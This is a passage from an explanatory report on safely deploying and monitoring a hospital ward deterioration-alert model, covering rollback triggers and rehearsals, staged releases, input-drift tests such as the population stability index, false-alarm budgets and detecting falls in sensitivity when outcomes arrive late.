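On an older version of Cloudflare's software, every request received a score of zero rather than an error page, so customers who blocked bots also blocked large numbers of real visitors. The equivalent on the ward would be a risk of zero for all 200 patients. An error message would be much safer, because without one no alerts would appear and the screen would look as it does on an unusually quiet day.

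Security systems also kept engineers from the tools they needed for the repair, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). The company has since created backup access for 18 important services. It now releases most configuration changes gradually, and software that cannot read a new file keeps using the old one. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 staff practised the emergency procedures. Before launch, the hospital can similarly check whether the engineer on night duty can still switch off the alert when the main login system is down.

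### Triggers and authority

The hospital can save some of the time that Cloudflare spent on diagnosis by agreeing in advance on signs that justify a rollback whatever their cause:

| Sign | When staff can see it | Who may order the rollback alone |
|---|---|---|
| A score appears beside the wrong patient | At once | Nurse in charge, for that ward; engineer on duty, for all wards |
| More than 20% of patients have no current score | By 8 a.m. | Engineer on duty |
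| More than half of all patients have the same score | Within minutes of the daily run | Engineer on duty |
| The wards receive fewer than 10 or more than 50 alerts in a day | Within minutes of the daily run | Engineer on duty or ward operations manager |
| The model finds no more deteriorating patients than the old rule | After weeks | Lead ward doctor |

The limits on daily alerts are wide because there are 27 alerts on an ordinary day and about 34 a day in a bad influenza season. The limits should catch a broken model without being triggered by a busy week. When only a few scores are missing, nurses apply the old rule to those patients and the model stays in use.

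A simple calculation shows why staff should not wait for certainty. Suppose no alerts have appeared, and the engineer thinks there is a probability *q* that the model has failed completely. If the hospital keeps the model, it will find on average 8 × (1 − *q*) patients that day. If it returns to the rule, it will find 7. Rolling back is better when

8 × (1 − *q*) < 7, or *q* > 1/8.

The engineer should therefore switch to the rule if the chance of a complete failure seems greater than about one in eight. The threshold is higher if the same fault might affect the rule, or if the switch itself is likely to cause mistakes.

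An engineer who has to wake three managers for permission will lose this advantage. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk specialists, published advice that auditors should check whether it is clear who can make each decision, including who can order an emergency stop. On the ward, each person listed in the table needs a deputy for nights and holidays. None of them should be criticized for a false alarm, or they will hesitate the next time. Restarting the model can require two people, such as the data engineer and the lead ward doctor, because a hurried restart may bring back the fault.

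Some triggers can start a rollback automatically. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a system that returns to the last good version when error rates, response times or processor use cross a limit. Software can measure these within minutes, but sensitivity on the ward takes longer to measure because outcomes arrive a day later and only 10 patients deteriorate each day. If the hospital automates the switch to the old rule, the software must also change the label on the screen, or nurses may read the rule's points as percentages.

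The cause of a rollback should affect how long the hospital waits before trying again. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic procedure that does this. After a rollback caused by corrupt input data, it allows no retraining until 200 clean cases have arrived in a row or a maximum wait has passed. After a rollback caused by poor accuracy, a severe further decline can end the wait early if enough labels are available and the inputs are clean. In one simulated data stream, this procedure resumed updating the model when a single fixed waiting period did not. The researchers added that stream after seeing their main results, so the evidence is thin. On the ward, 200 clean cases would be one day's scores.

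### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores the old software but not the data that the new software has changed. Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* reports that the most common obstacle to a rollback is a change in how programs write data or communicate. Suppose version 2 saves a patient's risk as 0.21, while version 1 saved it as the whole number 21. After a rollback, version 1 might round 0.21 down to zero when it plots the patient's trend.

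Amazon avoids this by splitting such a change into two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one. A few days later, once engineers have confirmed that every server has the first release, the second release starts writing the new format. If it fails, engineers can roll back to the first release, which can still read everything. They wait between the releases until they are fairly sure they won't need the original software, because it can't read the new format.

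Some changes have no technical remedy. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, gives sent e-mails and transferred money as examples, and recommends writing the correction procedure before anyone needs it. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a sales forecasting system, includes such a procedure for faulty forecasts that someone has already used. The correction identifies the affected versions and the required follow-up.

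The ward also needs a plan for patients who have already received faulty scores. If version 2 gives faulty scores for three days, 600 scores are suspect. Staff should list every patient who received one and recalculate the scores with the fallback. A doctor should first see the patients whom the fallback flags but version 2 did not. Staff can recalculate the scores only if the hospital has stored the inputs with each one. If a patient has already deteriorated without an alert, the hospital should investigate and explain to the family what happened.

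A rollback can become harder the longer a model runs, because postponed work can build up. Suppose an airline's corrosion model has postponed inspections on 30 of 100 aircraft. If the airline returns to fixed inspection intervals, up to 30 aircraft may become overdue on the same day, but the hangar may have room for only two a week. The airline would then have to ground aircraft or fly them without the inspections that the fixed schedule requires. To avoid this, it could let the model postpone only as many inspections at once as could be done in the hangar in time after a rollback.

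Staff also lose skills they do not use. Suppose a quarter of the ward nurses leave each year and their replacements never learn the old rule. After two years, 1 − 0.75² = 44% of the nurses will never have used it, and the others will be out of practice. The hospital should teach the rule to every new nurse and have each ward use it for a day every few months. A doctor can still receive the model's alerts that day, so that patients do not lose its protection.

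### Releasing in stages

A staged release, which software engineers call a canary release, puts a new version into use for a small share of cases before the rest. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails on 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail, and engineers can withdraw it before most users notice.

On the ward, 5% of patients is 10 patients a day, with one deterioration every two days. That is enough to reveal a crash on the first morning and missing data fairly quickly. If the software fails to score 20% of patients at random, the chance that at least one of the 10 has no score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

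A moderate loss of sensitivity is harder to detect. In a month, only about 15 of the patients in the first stage will deteriorate, and a model with 80% sensitivity should find 12 of them. Suppose the hospital decides to investigate if the model finds 9 or fewer. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the hospital will notice only 28% of the time, and if sensitivity is still 80%, it will raise a false alarm 6% of the time. In earlier work on new app features, Uber estimated that it needed about 18,000 users to rule out a 3% worsening in one typical measure. Uber can gather that many users quickly, but the hospital's first stage includes 10 patients a day. The hospital can work out how many events it needs for such a test as part of its regular monitoring.

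Extending the first stage to solve this could mean that staff miss more patients. If version 1 of the model finds one more patient a day than the old rule, keeping 95% of patients on the rule for a month means that staff miss 28 or 29 patients whom the model would have found. The silent trial has already measured sensitivity on all wards, so the first stage can be short and concentrate on what the trial could not test, such as whether alerts reach nurses' screens and whether nurses answer them. One or two weeks should be enough if they include nights, a weekend and the busiest hours. Google notes that some faults appear only under heavy load.

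In practice, the hospital would start with a whole ward of perhaps 20 patients, because nurses using two methods on the same ward could easily confuse them. But one ward may have sicker patients than another, so a difference in results between wards may have nothing to do with the release. The hospital can avoid this problem by calculating both versions' scores for every patient and showing the new ones only on the first ward. It can then compare the two versions on all 10 deteriorations a day. Alerts that staff act on will still affect the recorded outcomes on the first ward.

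Sadeghian and colleagues tested a two-stage release on 13 data streams. The new model received 20% of the cases in the first stage and all of them in the second. With their standard settings, the stages lengthened each update by 3,700 cases, partly because the procedure had to wait for labels twice. At 200 scores a day, the added delay would be more than 18 days. When retraining required few resources, removing the stages improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams, although it also removed the possibility of a rollback.

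That result is a good reason to expect staged releases to delay good models as well as bad ones, but it does not show that a hospital can skip them. The measure penalized every wrong prediction equally, and its lowest penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction. In a hospital, missing a patient is far worse than raising a false alert, and a bad model released to every ward at once could miss patients on all of them.

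A staged release can also let a faulty change through. On 29 October 2025, an incompatible configuration passed every check in the staged release system of Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering web traffic. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that a delayed clean-up task ran after the checks and caused a crash. By then, the system had saved the faulty configuration as its "last known good" copy, which it would use for an automatic rollback. Restarting the affected servers' main process took about 4.5 hours because it had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations.

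Microsoft has since made it easier to return to any earlier copy. The hospital should likewise keep at least two earlier releases and never let software overwrite them automatically. It should label a release "known good" only after receiving outcomes for the release's first few hundred deteriorating patients, which takes about a month once all wards use it.

### Rehearsing the rollback

ISACA advises auditors to ask to see a rehearsal and a working kill switch, and not to accept an assurance that a rollback would be possible. Amazon tests its software by installing a new version on about half the servers, then on all of them, and then going back in the same stages. Its engineers once missed a fault because each service in the test environment ran on a single server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side. The hospital's rehearsal should likewise include the period when only some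 wards have returned to the rule. A patient who moves between wards during that hour could otherwise get no score from either method.

The hospital can run the rehearsal like this:

1. An observer sends the engineer on duty a realistic message, such as "no alerts on any ward this morning". The engineer should not be the person who wrote the instructions. At least one rehearsal takes place at night without warning.
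2. The engineer stops any automatic updates, withdraws the model and starts the old rule. A second person checks every ward and every server.
3. The engineer runs the restored software on a fixed set of cases and compares the outputs with stored ones.
4. Nurses calculate the rule by hand for 20 current patients, and the observer compares their results with the computer's.
5. The ward operations manager informs the wards and calls in the staff for a manual review, in case the rule fails too.
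6. The team reinstalls the model and runs its fixed cases again.

A doctor who is not taking part in the exercise continues to receive the model's alerts throughout and acts on any that the rule misses. The observer records the results:

| Measure | Pass |
|---|---|
| Time from the first message to the decision | At most 15 minutes |
| Time from the decision until the last ward is using the rule | At most 45 minutes |
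| Outputs on 350 fixed cases | The rule's points match exactly; the model's probabilities match to four decimal places, and every alert decision is the same |
| Hand calculations for 20 current patients | All match the computer's |
| Staff informed | 19 of 20 randomly chosen nurses can name the method in use and what it requires of them |
| Patients who moved between wards | Every one has a current score |
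| Fallback staffed | Named staff are available for all 10 hours of manual review, and the first starts within an hour |

The observer times the decision separately because Cloudflare's outage would have looked much shorter if the clock had started when engineers chose to restore the file. The two limits add up to the hour in claim 6.

The 350 cases could consist of 300 random patients and 50 chosen because they are likely to produce errors, such as those with missing results, extreme values or scores just above or below the threshold. If more than 1% of patients would get a different output, the chance that all 300 random cases match is below 5%. The chosen cases can't support an estimate like this, but they are more likely to expose a wrong unit or a changed way of filling in missing values. Because all the cases are stored records, they can't show whether the live feed has changed since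 the hospital last used the rule, so the hand calculations in step 4 test for that.

If any row fails, the hospital takes the action it set for claim 6 until the team passes a new rehearsal. It should also repeat the fixed cases after every update to the libraries, the laboratory feed or the patient record system, since any of these updates can break the fallback even if nobody has changed it.

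## Detecting changes in the input data

A release that passes every rehearsal can still fail if the data it receives change. The hospital learns a patient's outcome at least a day after the score, but it has the inputs immediately and can check them each morning before nurses act on the alerts. The easiest checks look for data that are plainly wrong. Statistical tests then compare current patients with earlier ones. They need more care because they can raise many alarms when nothing has changed.

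### Missing, impossible and outdated values

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. For data on their way to a model, the properties they list include format, completeness, freshness and consistency. On the ward, these could become the following daily checks:

| Check | Limit | A fault it can catch |
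|---|---|---|
| Patients | Everyone on the ward list appears exactly once | A broken link between the bed system and the model |
| Missing values | 59 to 101 of 200 patients have no lactate result | A new laboratory code that the model does not recognise |
| Impossible values | No breathing rate below 4 or above 70 | Typing errors, or two columns swapped |
| Stale data | At least 95% of vital signs are less than 12 hours old | A feed that has stopped updating |
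| Units | Each ward's median is between half and twice its usual value | Results in mg/dL instead of mmol/L |
| Categories | No code that was absent from the training data | A renamed ward or a new type of admission |

If 40% of patients normally have no lactate test, about 80 of 200 will have no result, and chance typically moves that number by √(200 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 7. Allowing three times that much in either direction sets the limits for missing lactate at 59 and 101. A sudden drop in missing results also deserves attention because software may have begun to fill the gaps with a default value.

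Staff should check units ward by ward. A normal lactate of 1.2 mmol/L is about 11 mg/dL, and a range check will accept an 11 recorded in the wrong unit because very ill patients can reach 11 mmol/L. If one ward of 20 patients changes units, the median for all 200 patients hardly moves, but that ward's median rises ninefold.

Stale data can pass every plausibility check. If the feed freezes and delivers yesterday's readings again, the values are realistic and their distribution looks typical. The hospital therefore needs to store the time of each measurement, and can also count how many readings are identical to the previous day's.

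A software fault can also produce a believable value. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service whose software fails to match some users with their listening records and enters zero for their activity, so they appear to have lost interest. On the ward, a failed match with the medication records could make patients appear to take no drugs. A separate flag showing whether each zero came from a record or a failed match would expose the problem.

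Some direct evidence supports these simple checks. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four unchanged models at a large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months. One, like the ward alert, used records to predict transfers to intensive care within 24 hours. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 before release to 0.71 after the first six months, meaning its predictions had become too extreme. Worse calibration went with more missing inputs (a standardised association of −0.42) and data arriving later (−0.35), but hardly at all with changes in patient demographics (−0.05). These are correlations from about two years of monthly figures, and two things that get worse over time will correlate even if neither causes the other. They are still a reason to check the feed before testing whether patient demographics have changed.

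### The population stability index

Some changes in the input data leave every value plausible. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists new reagent lots, analysers, coding practices and patient mix among the causes of shifts in laboratory data. To find such changes, staff compare the current distribution of an input with its distribution in a reference period.

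Banks commonly do this with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the input into bins and calculate

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*),

where *q* is a bin's share in the reference period, *p* is its current share, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose the ward's patients become older:

| Age | Reference | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022 |
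| 65 to 79 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 80 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

The usual rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 needs no action. The rule dates from a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, who put the limit for a substantial change at 0.25. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, repeats the rule with an upper limit of 0.2. Neither limit is based on evidence about when a model begins to fail. In the example, the number of patients aged 80 and over has risen from 40 to 60 a day, but the PSI is still below 0.1, so a hospital following the rule would take no action.

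PSI can't detect a change within a bin, such as a shift from patients aged 80 to patients aged 95. It also becomes infinite when a bin is empty in only one of the two periods (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*). If a program avoids this by replacing zero with 0.0001, an empty bin that normally holds 10% of patients adds 0.69 to the PSI. Another program may leave the bin out and report no problem.

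### How often PSI raises a false alarm

Even if nothing has changed, today's 200 patients will not match the reference exactly. For small differences, ln(*p* / *q*) is close to (*p* − *q*) / *q*, so PSI is close to the sum of (*p* − *q*)² / *q*. Statisticians know how that sum behaves under chance alone. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, give the result as

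PSI ≈ (1/*n* + 1/*m*) × χ²,

where *n* is the number of current patients and *m* the number in the reference. χ² is a chi-square variable with one fewer degrees of freedom than there are bins, which means that its average is the number of bins minus one.

With 10 bins, 200 patients a day and a reference of 20,000 patient-days, the multiplier is 0.00505. PSI then averages 9 × 0.00505 = 0.045 when nothing has changed. It exceeds 0.1 when the chi-square variable is above 19.8, which happens on about 2% of days, so a model with 40 inputs will produce about 0.8 false alarms a day. If the hospital runs the same check on a ward with 50 patients a day, the average PSI without any change is 0.18, and each input crosses the threshold on more than 80% of days.

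How often chance alone pushes PSI above 0.1 also depends on the number of bins. With the three age bands and 200 patients, it would happen only about once in 20,000 days. The same threshold is therefore far too strict for one input and very lax for another.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, simulated a million samples at each of several sizes and tested them against the 0.25 threshold for the population stability index (PSI). With 10 bins and no change in the population, the PSI exceeded the threshold in 24% of samples of 50, compared with the 19% that the chi-square formula predicts. When the population had shifted by a PSI of 0.1, the sample PSI exceeded the threshold in 55% of samples of 50 and almost no samples of 500. So the same shift could lead a small bank to rebuild its model and a large bank to take no action.

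### Three other tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. It compares the share of patients at or below each value in the two periods and takes the largest gap. In the age example, 50% of patients used to be under 65 and now 40% are, a gap of 10 percentage points. With 200 patients and a reference of 20,000, chance alone produces a gap larger than

1.36 × √(1/200 + 1/20,000) ≈ 9.7 points

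on about 5% of days, so the test just detects the change. With 50 patients, the gap would have to exceed 19 points.

Very large samples have the reverse problem, because a test can flag a change that hardly anyone would care about. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose share of male customers goes from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which is highly significant.

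The KS test can also miss a change among the sickest patients. Suppose the share of patients who breathe more than 30 times a minute triples from 2% to 6%. The largest gap may be only 4 points, well below the limit of 9.7. A count would detect the change easily, because a hospital that expects 4 such patients a day would see 12 or more by chance less than once in a thousand days. Staff should count patients directly for the few values that matter most clinically.

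PSI and the KS test check one input at a time, so they can miss serious faults that change only the relationships between inputs. For example, if a fault attaches each lactate result to the wrong patient, the distribution of every input stays the same, but the fast-breathing patients are no longer the ones with high lactate.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares all the inputs together. It starts from a formula that rates how similar two patients are, from 1 for identical records towards 0 for very different ones. It then calculates

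MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the current group − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

If the groups come from the same population, the result is close to zero. To find out how large a result chance could produce, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, 2026) pooled 200 reference cases with 200 current ones, shuffled them into two new groups 999 times and recalculated the result each time. If 9 of the 999 shuffled results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9) / (1 + 999) = 1%.

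MMD depends on how the similarity formula weighs the inputs, and a large change in one of 40 inputs may barely affect it. It also needs a lot of data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used an MMD test to look for a rising share of male patients among chest X-rays. With 4,000 images, the test gave a significant result once the share had increased by 40%, but it never did with 500. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

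The classifier test, also called adversarial validation, trains a second model to distinguish current patients from reference patients. Staff measure its AUROC on records not used in training. A result near 0.5 means the model can't distinguish the groups. The classifier also shows which inputs it used to separate them, which makes an alarm easier to investigate. But it can find only the kinds of difference it is built to represent. A simple weighted sum of the inputs would miss the misfiled lactate results, while a model that captures interactions between inputs could find them. Staff must also remove dates and patient numbers, or the classifier will separate the groups perfectly without revealing anything useful.

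### Thirty days without drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five detectors raise an alarm when the data has not drifted. For each of 30 days, Singh drew a random batch from a public census dataset with 14 inputs and about 30,000 people, then counted the days with an alarm. Singh repeated this five times. PSI used 10 bins and a threshold of 0.2, and the classifier test raised an alarm at an AUROC of 0.6. The fifth detector, LSDD, estimates the difference between two distributions directly.

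| Detector | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 150 | Batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 days | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A detector that raises few false alarms is of little use if it also misses real changes. When Singh gradually raised people's ages in the data by up to 20 years, the KS test detected the change on up to 90% of days and the classifier on up to 46%, while MMD almost never detected it. Singh suggests that MMD's default settings caused this.

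The result for PSI with batches of 50 agrees with the chi-square formula, which predicts an alarm almost every day if any of the 14 inputs can raise one. With batches of 100, the formula predicts about 7 alarm days, but Singh counted 29. Sparse bins may explain some of the difference. For example, most people in the census data have no capital gains, so that input cannot be divided into ten equally full bins.

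Other figures are harder to accept. A KS test at the 5% level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days on a single input, but Singh reports between 0.2 and 0.4 for all 14 inputs. Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when there are many, greatly reduced false alarms, but the tables show identical results with and without it. The study also gives the wrong corrected limit, 0.007 instead of 0.0036 (0.05 / 14). The experiment is still good evidence against using a fixed PSI threshold on small batches, since theory and Potgieter's simulations support the same conclusion. But it can't show the correction's benefits or drawbacks, and one dataset is too little to rank the detectors.

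### Choosing a reference period

Hospital data change with the seasons, as *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* notes, so what counts as a change depends on the reference period. Suppose 10% of the ward's patients have a respiratory infection in July and 25% in January. If July is the reference, this input has a PSI of 0.165 in an ordinary January and triggers alarms for weeks.

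A reference covering the whole year, with an average of 17.5%, avoids those alarms but can hide a fault. If the records showed infections in only 10% of patients in January, the most likely explanation would be that staff or software had stopped recording them properly. PSI would be 0.05 against the yearly average but 0.165 against earlier Januaries. The hospital should therefore use the same weeks of previous years. Two years of data from the four weeks around the date give 11,200 patient-days, which is enough, because a larger reference hardly changes 1/*n* + 1/*m* once *m* is much larger than *n*. If one of those winters had an exceptional epidemic, staff should leave it out or add a third year.

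Comparing each month with the month before limits the effect of seasons, but it can hide slow drift because the reference drifts too. If the age shift in the earlier example took ten months, at one percentage point a month, PSI from one month to the next would stay below 0.001, apart from chance variation, but PSI against a fixed reference would reach 0.063. A comparison with recent weeks is useful for finding sudden breaks, as long as the hospital also keeps a fixed reference and stores it with the release.

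Comparing current input data with the training data shows whether the model now scores patients unlike those it was trained on. This comparison matters most before release and after a change in the hospital's services.

### Many tests and an alarm budget

If the hospital tests 40 inputs a day at the usual 5% level, it can expect two false alarms a day. If the inputs were independent, at least one false alarm would occur on 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87% of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each input is tested at 0.05 / 40 = 0.125%. False alarms then occur on at most 5% of days, or about 18 days a year. For PSI with 10 bins, this raises the alarm threshold from 0.085 to about 0.14, so the hospital will miss some smaller changes. The correction is stricter than necessary when inputs move together, as the two blood pressure readings do.

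In interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), engineers said that frequent false alarms led staff to silence alerts, which can hide real drops in performance. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) reports that at Meta, alerts based on large differences between distributions produced too many false alarms, especially with many inputs, while simple format checks let a lot of corrupted data through.

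A hospital can set its PSI limit according to how many false alarms its staff have time to investigate. Suppose the data engineer has time for one a month. Testing 40 inputs every day for 30 days makes 1,200 tests, so each may have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,200. With 10 bins and 200 patients per test, that gives a PSI limit of 0.143. The common threshold of 0.1 would produce a false alarm in less than two days on average.

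Testing less often makes each test more sensitive. If 40 new patients arrive each day, a weekly test on the week's 280 new patients could use a PSI limit of 0.084 without exceeding the allowed number of false alarms. Sudden faults need to be found sooner, but the daily checks for missing, stale and impossible values should find most of them. Slower changes, such as an ageing population, rarely need a same-day response.

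The formula becomes unreliable when bins hold only a few patients, so a small ward should find its limit by simulation, using the method Du Pisanie and colleagues describe. A program draws 50 simulated patients according to the reference shares, calculates PSI, and repeats this many times. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,200, the limit is the PSI value that about 83 of 100,000 repetitions exceed.

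Staff should then replay a normal year of real data and count the alarms, because real patients are not independent samples. Most of Tuesday's patients were already there on Monday, so one unusual group can set off the same alarm for several days. A second alarm the next morning therefore does little to confirm the first.

The budget can be split unequally among the inputs. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a model for US veterans, compared how much each input shifted with how strongly it affected the prediction. The ward could likewise give half its budget to the five inputs that affect the score most. Their PSI limit would fall to about 0.125, while the limit for the other 35 would rise to 0.15.

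Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether the change exceeds a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points in any bin, rather than whether there is any change. This is closer to what a hospital wants to know, and it prevents alarms over trivial shifts in large samples. However, the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. In their example with 10,000 customers and 20 bins, it is only 0.15 percentage points, so many trivial shifts would still raise alarms. The hospital should choose a fixed tolerance based on how much a shift would affect patients' scores.

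### Input drift and lost performance

The main objection to all these tests is that a change in the inputs is a poor guide to whether the model still finds deteriorating patients, which is what the hospital wants to know. Leest and colleagues note that a failed match between tables may empty a whole group of inputs with little effect on the model's performance, while a short delay in another input may seriously damage it.

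Badea and colleagues altered how models that read chest X-rays represent the images internally, in ways that mathematically could not affect any output. An MMD test on that representation raised an alarm in all six cases. In two other models, they made six changes that did alter the outputs, and some of these made the predictions less accurate. The same kind of test detected none of the six. Because they constructed the changes deliberately, the results show that the test can fail in both ways, but not how often it does.

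*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested a detector of input drift on simulated radio signals. Set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector flagged 43% of batches in one harmless condition and only 13% in one where the model's errors had become much larger. Radio signals differ greatly from patient records, but a hospital that relied on a detector that behaved this way would be more likely to investigate a harmless change in its data than a harmful one.

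Input tests cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs do not (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026). A new treatment can cause such a shift.

Still, some input drift does cause harm. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed a fraud detector that got steadily worse as its inputs shifted. The study found no significant change in the relation between inputs and fraud, but a test can miss such a change, so the shift in inputs may not have been the only cause. The mechanism is easier to see in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, where a model for diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity of between 50% and 79%, depending on patients' ethnic group. If the group with 50% sensitivity grew from 10% to 30% of the people with the disease, and sensitivity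 was 79% for everyone else, overall sensitivity would fall from 76% to 70% even though it hadn't changed within any group.

Input checks are most useful for finding data faults, because the hospital can repair a broken feed the same morning without waiting for outcomes. They can also reveal that the patients no longer match those in the silent trial. If blood tests shift when the heart surgery ward opens, the lead ward doctor should ask whether the evidence for claim 1 still covers everyone the model scores.

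The hospital should investigate a drift alarm rather than retrain the model or withdraw it automatically. It should reserve automatic action for the signs it agreed on before release, such as more than 20% of patients lacking a current score. It should also keep a dated record of smaller alarms. For example, if sensitivity is later found to have fallen in March, a recorded but unexplained shift in lactate on 3 March gives investigators a place to start.

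## Detecting a fall in performance when outcomes arrive late

Only outcomes show whether the model still identifies the patients who deteriorate, because its performance can fall even when the input checks find nothing wrong. On the ward, outcomes arrive one day late, but detecting a fall in performance takes longer. Only 10 patients deteriorate each day, so the hospital needs several days of outcomes to distinguish a worse model from chance.

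### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose sensitivity falls from 80% to 65%, which makes the model worse than the old scoring rule. The hospital wants a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall (its "power"). The number of deteriorating patients it needs is

*n* = [1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)]² / (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 50.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In practice, the hospital would raise an alarm if the model had found 35 or fewer of the last 50 deteriorating patients. Smaller falls take much longer to detect:

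| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Events needed | Whole hospital, 10 a day | Group B, 1 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | about 50 | 5 days | 50 days |
| 70% | about 110 | 11 days | 110 days |
| 75% | about 420 | 42 days | 420 days |

The label delay adds a day to each figure. At 65% sensitivity the wards would miss 3.5 patients a day instead of 2, or about nine more than usual over the six days before the first alarm.

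All 50 events also have to come after the fall. If sensitivity drops to 65% with ten days of the month left, the monthly figure in claim 1 will be about 75%, because it includes the twenty days before the drop. The hospital might then learn of the fall only from the next month's figure, 40 days after it happened. The AUROC, a more general measure, does not solve this. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes it as easy to interpret but slow to reveal a change.

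Late outcomes can also arrive in a misleading order. If an airline first inspects the places its corrosion model rates as high risk, it soon learns about false alarms. It finds the corrosion the model missed only at the postponed inspections, years later, and until then it learns almost nothing about the most dangerous errors from the available outcomes.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

False alarms add up over repeated tests just as they do over many inputs. If the hospital tests each new block of 50 events, it runs 73 tests a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 98% even if the model never changes. Checking the latest 50 events every day creates more opportunities for a false alarm.

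Checking a model every day raises the chance of a false alarm, even if each check pools that day's outcomes with all the earlier ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with data whose distribution never changed. An ordinary test with a 10% limit on false alarms stayed within that limit when they applied it once, but when they applied it after every new observation, the share of simulations with a false alarm soon passed 10%.

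The hospital could make each test stricter, as it did for its 40 inputs. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 365 daily tests to at most 5%, it would have to limit the chance in each test to 0.014%. Detecting the fall to 65% would then take about 160 events, or 16 days instead of 5. This correction wastes some statistical power, because tests on overlapping data tend to give the same result.

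### A test that allows continuous checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that staff can check as often as they like. For the ward alert, it would work as follows:

1. Staff choose an error measure that lies between 0 and 1. Here, each deteriorating patient counts as 1 if the model missed them and 0 if it found them, so the average is the miss rate.
2. They calculate an upper bound on the miss rate at release. The model missed 200 of 1,000 patients in the past records. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 points, which gives an upper bound of 23.9% with 95% confidence.
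3. As outcomes arrive, they update a lower bound on the average miss rate since release. This bound must have a 95% chance of being right at every look, not just at one chosen in advance.
4. They set a tolerance, for example 5 points, and raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds 23.9% + 5% = 28.9%.

If the average miss rate since release never exceeds the rate at release by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, however long the test runs.

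The lower bound in step 3 is the observed miss rate minus a safety margin. One simple margin that remains valid at every look, though not the one Podkopaev and Ramdas use, is

√[(*n*/4 + 10) × ln((*n*/4 + 10) / 0.025)] / *n*,

where *n* is the number of deteriorating patients so far. The margin is 16 points after 100 patients and 6 points after 630. If the miss rate is 35% from the first day, the lower bound therefore passes 28.9% after about 630 patients, or 63 days.

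Much of that delay comes from uncertainty about the miss rate at release. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, and claim 1 already contains one, since a sensitivity of 75% is a miss rate of 25%. With that limit, the alarm comes after about 24 days, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

The test assumes that the error measure is bounded, that cases are independent and that the recorded outcomes are correct, but it assumes nothing about how the data change. Cases on a ward are only roughly independent. Few patients deteriorate twice in one stay, but one faulty monitor can cause several misses in the same week.

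In experiments on images of handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas set an alarm for when the model's error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. They blurred some images, drew zigzags over others and shifted others sideways. Only the shifted images, which look the least damaged to a person, consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger the alarm. A test for any change in the images could not have shown which changes raised the error rate that much.

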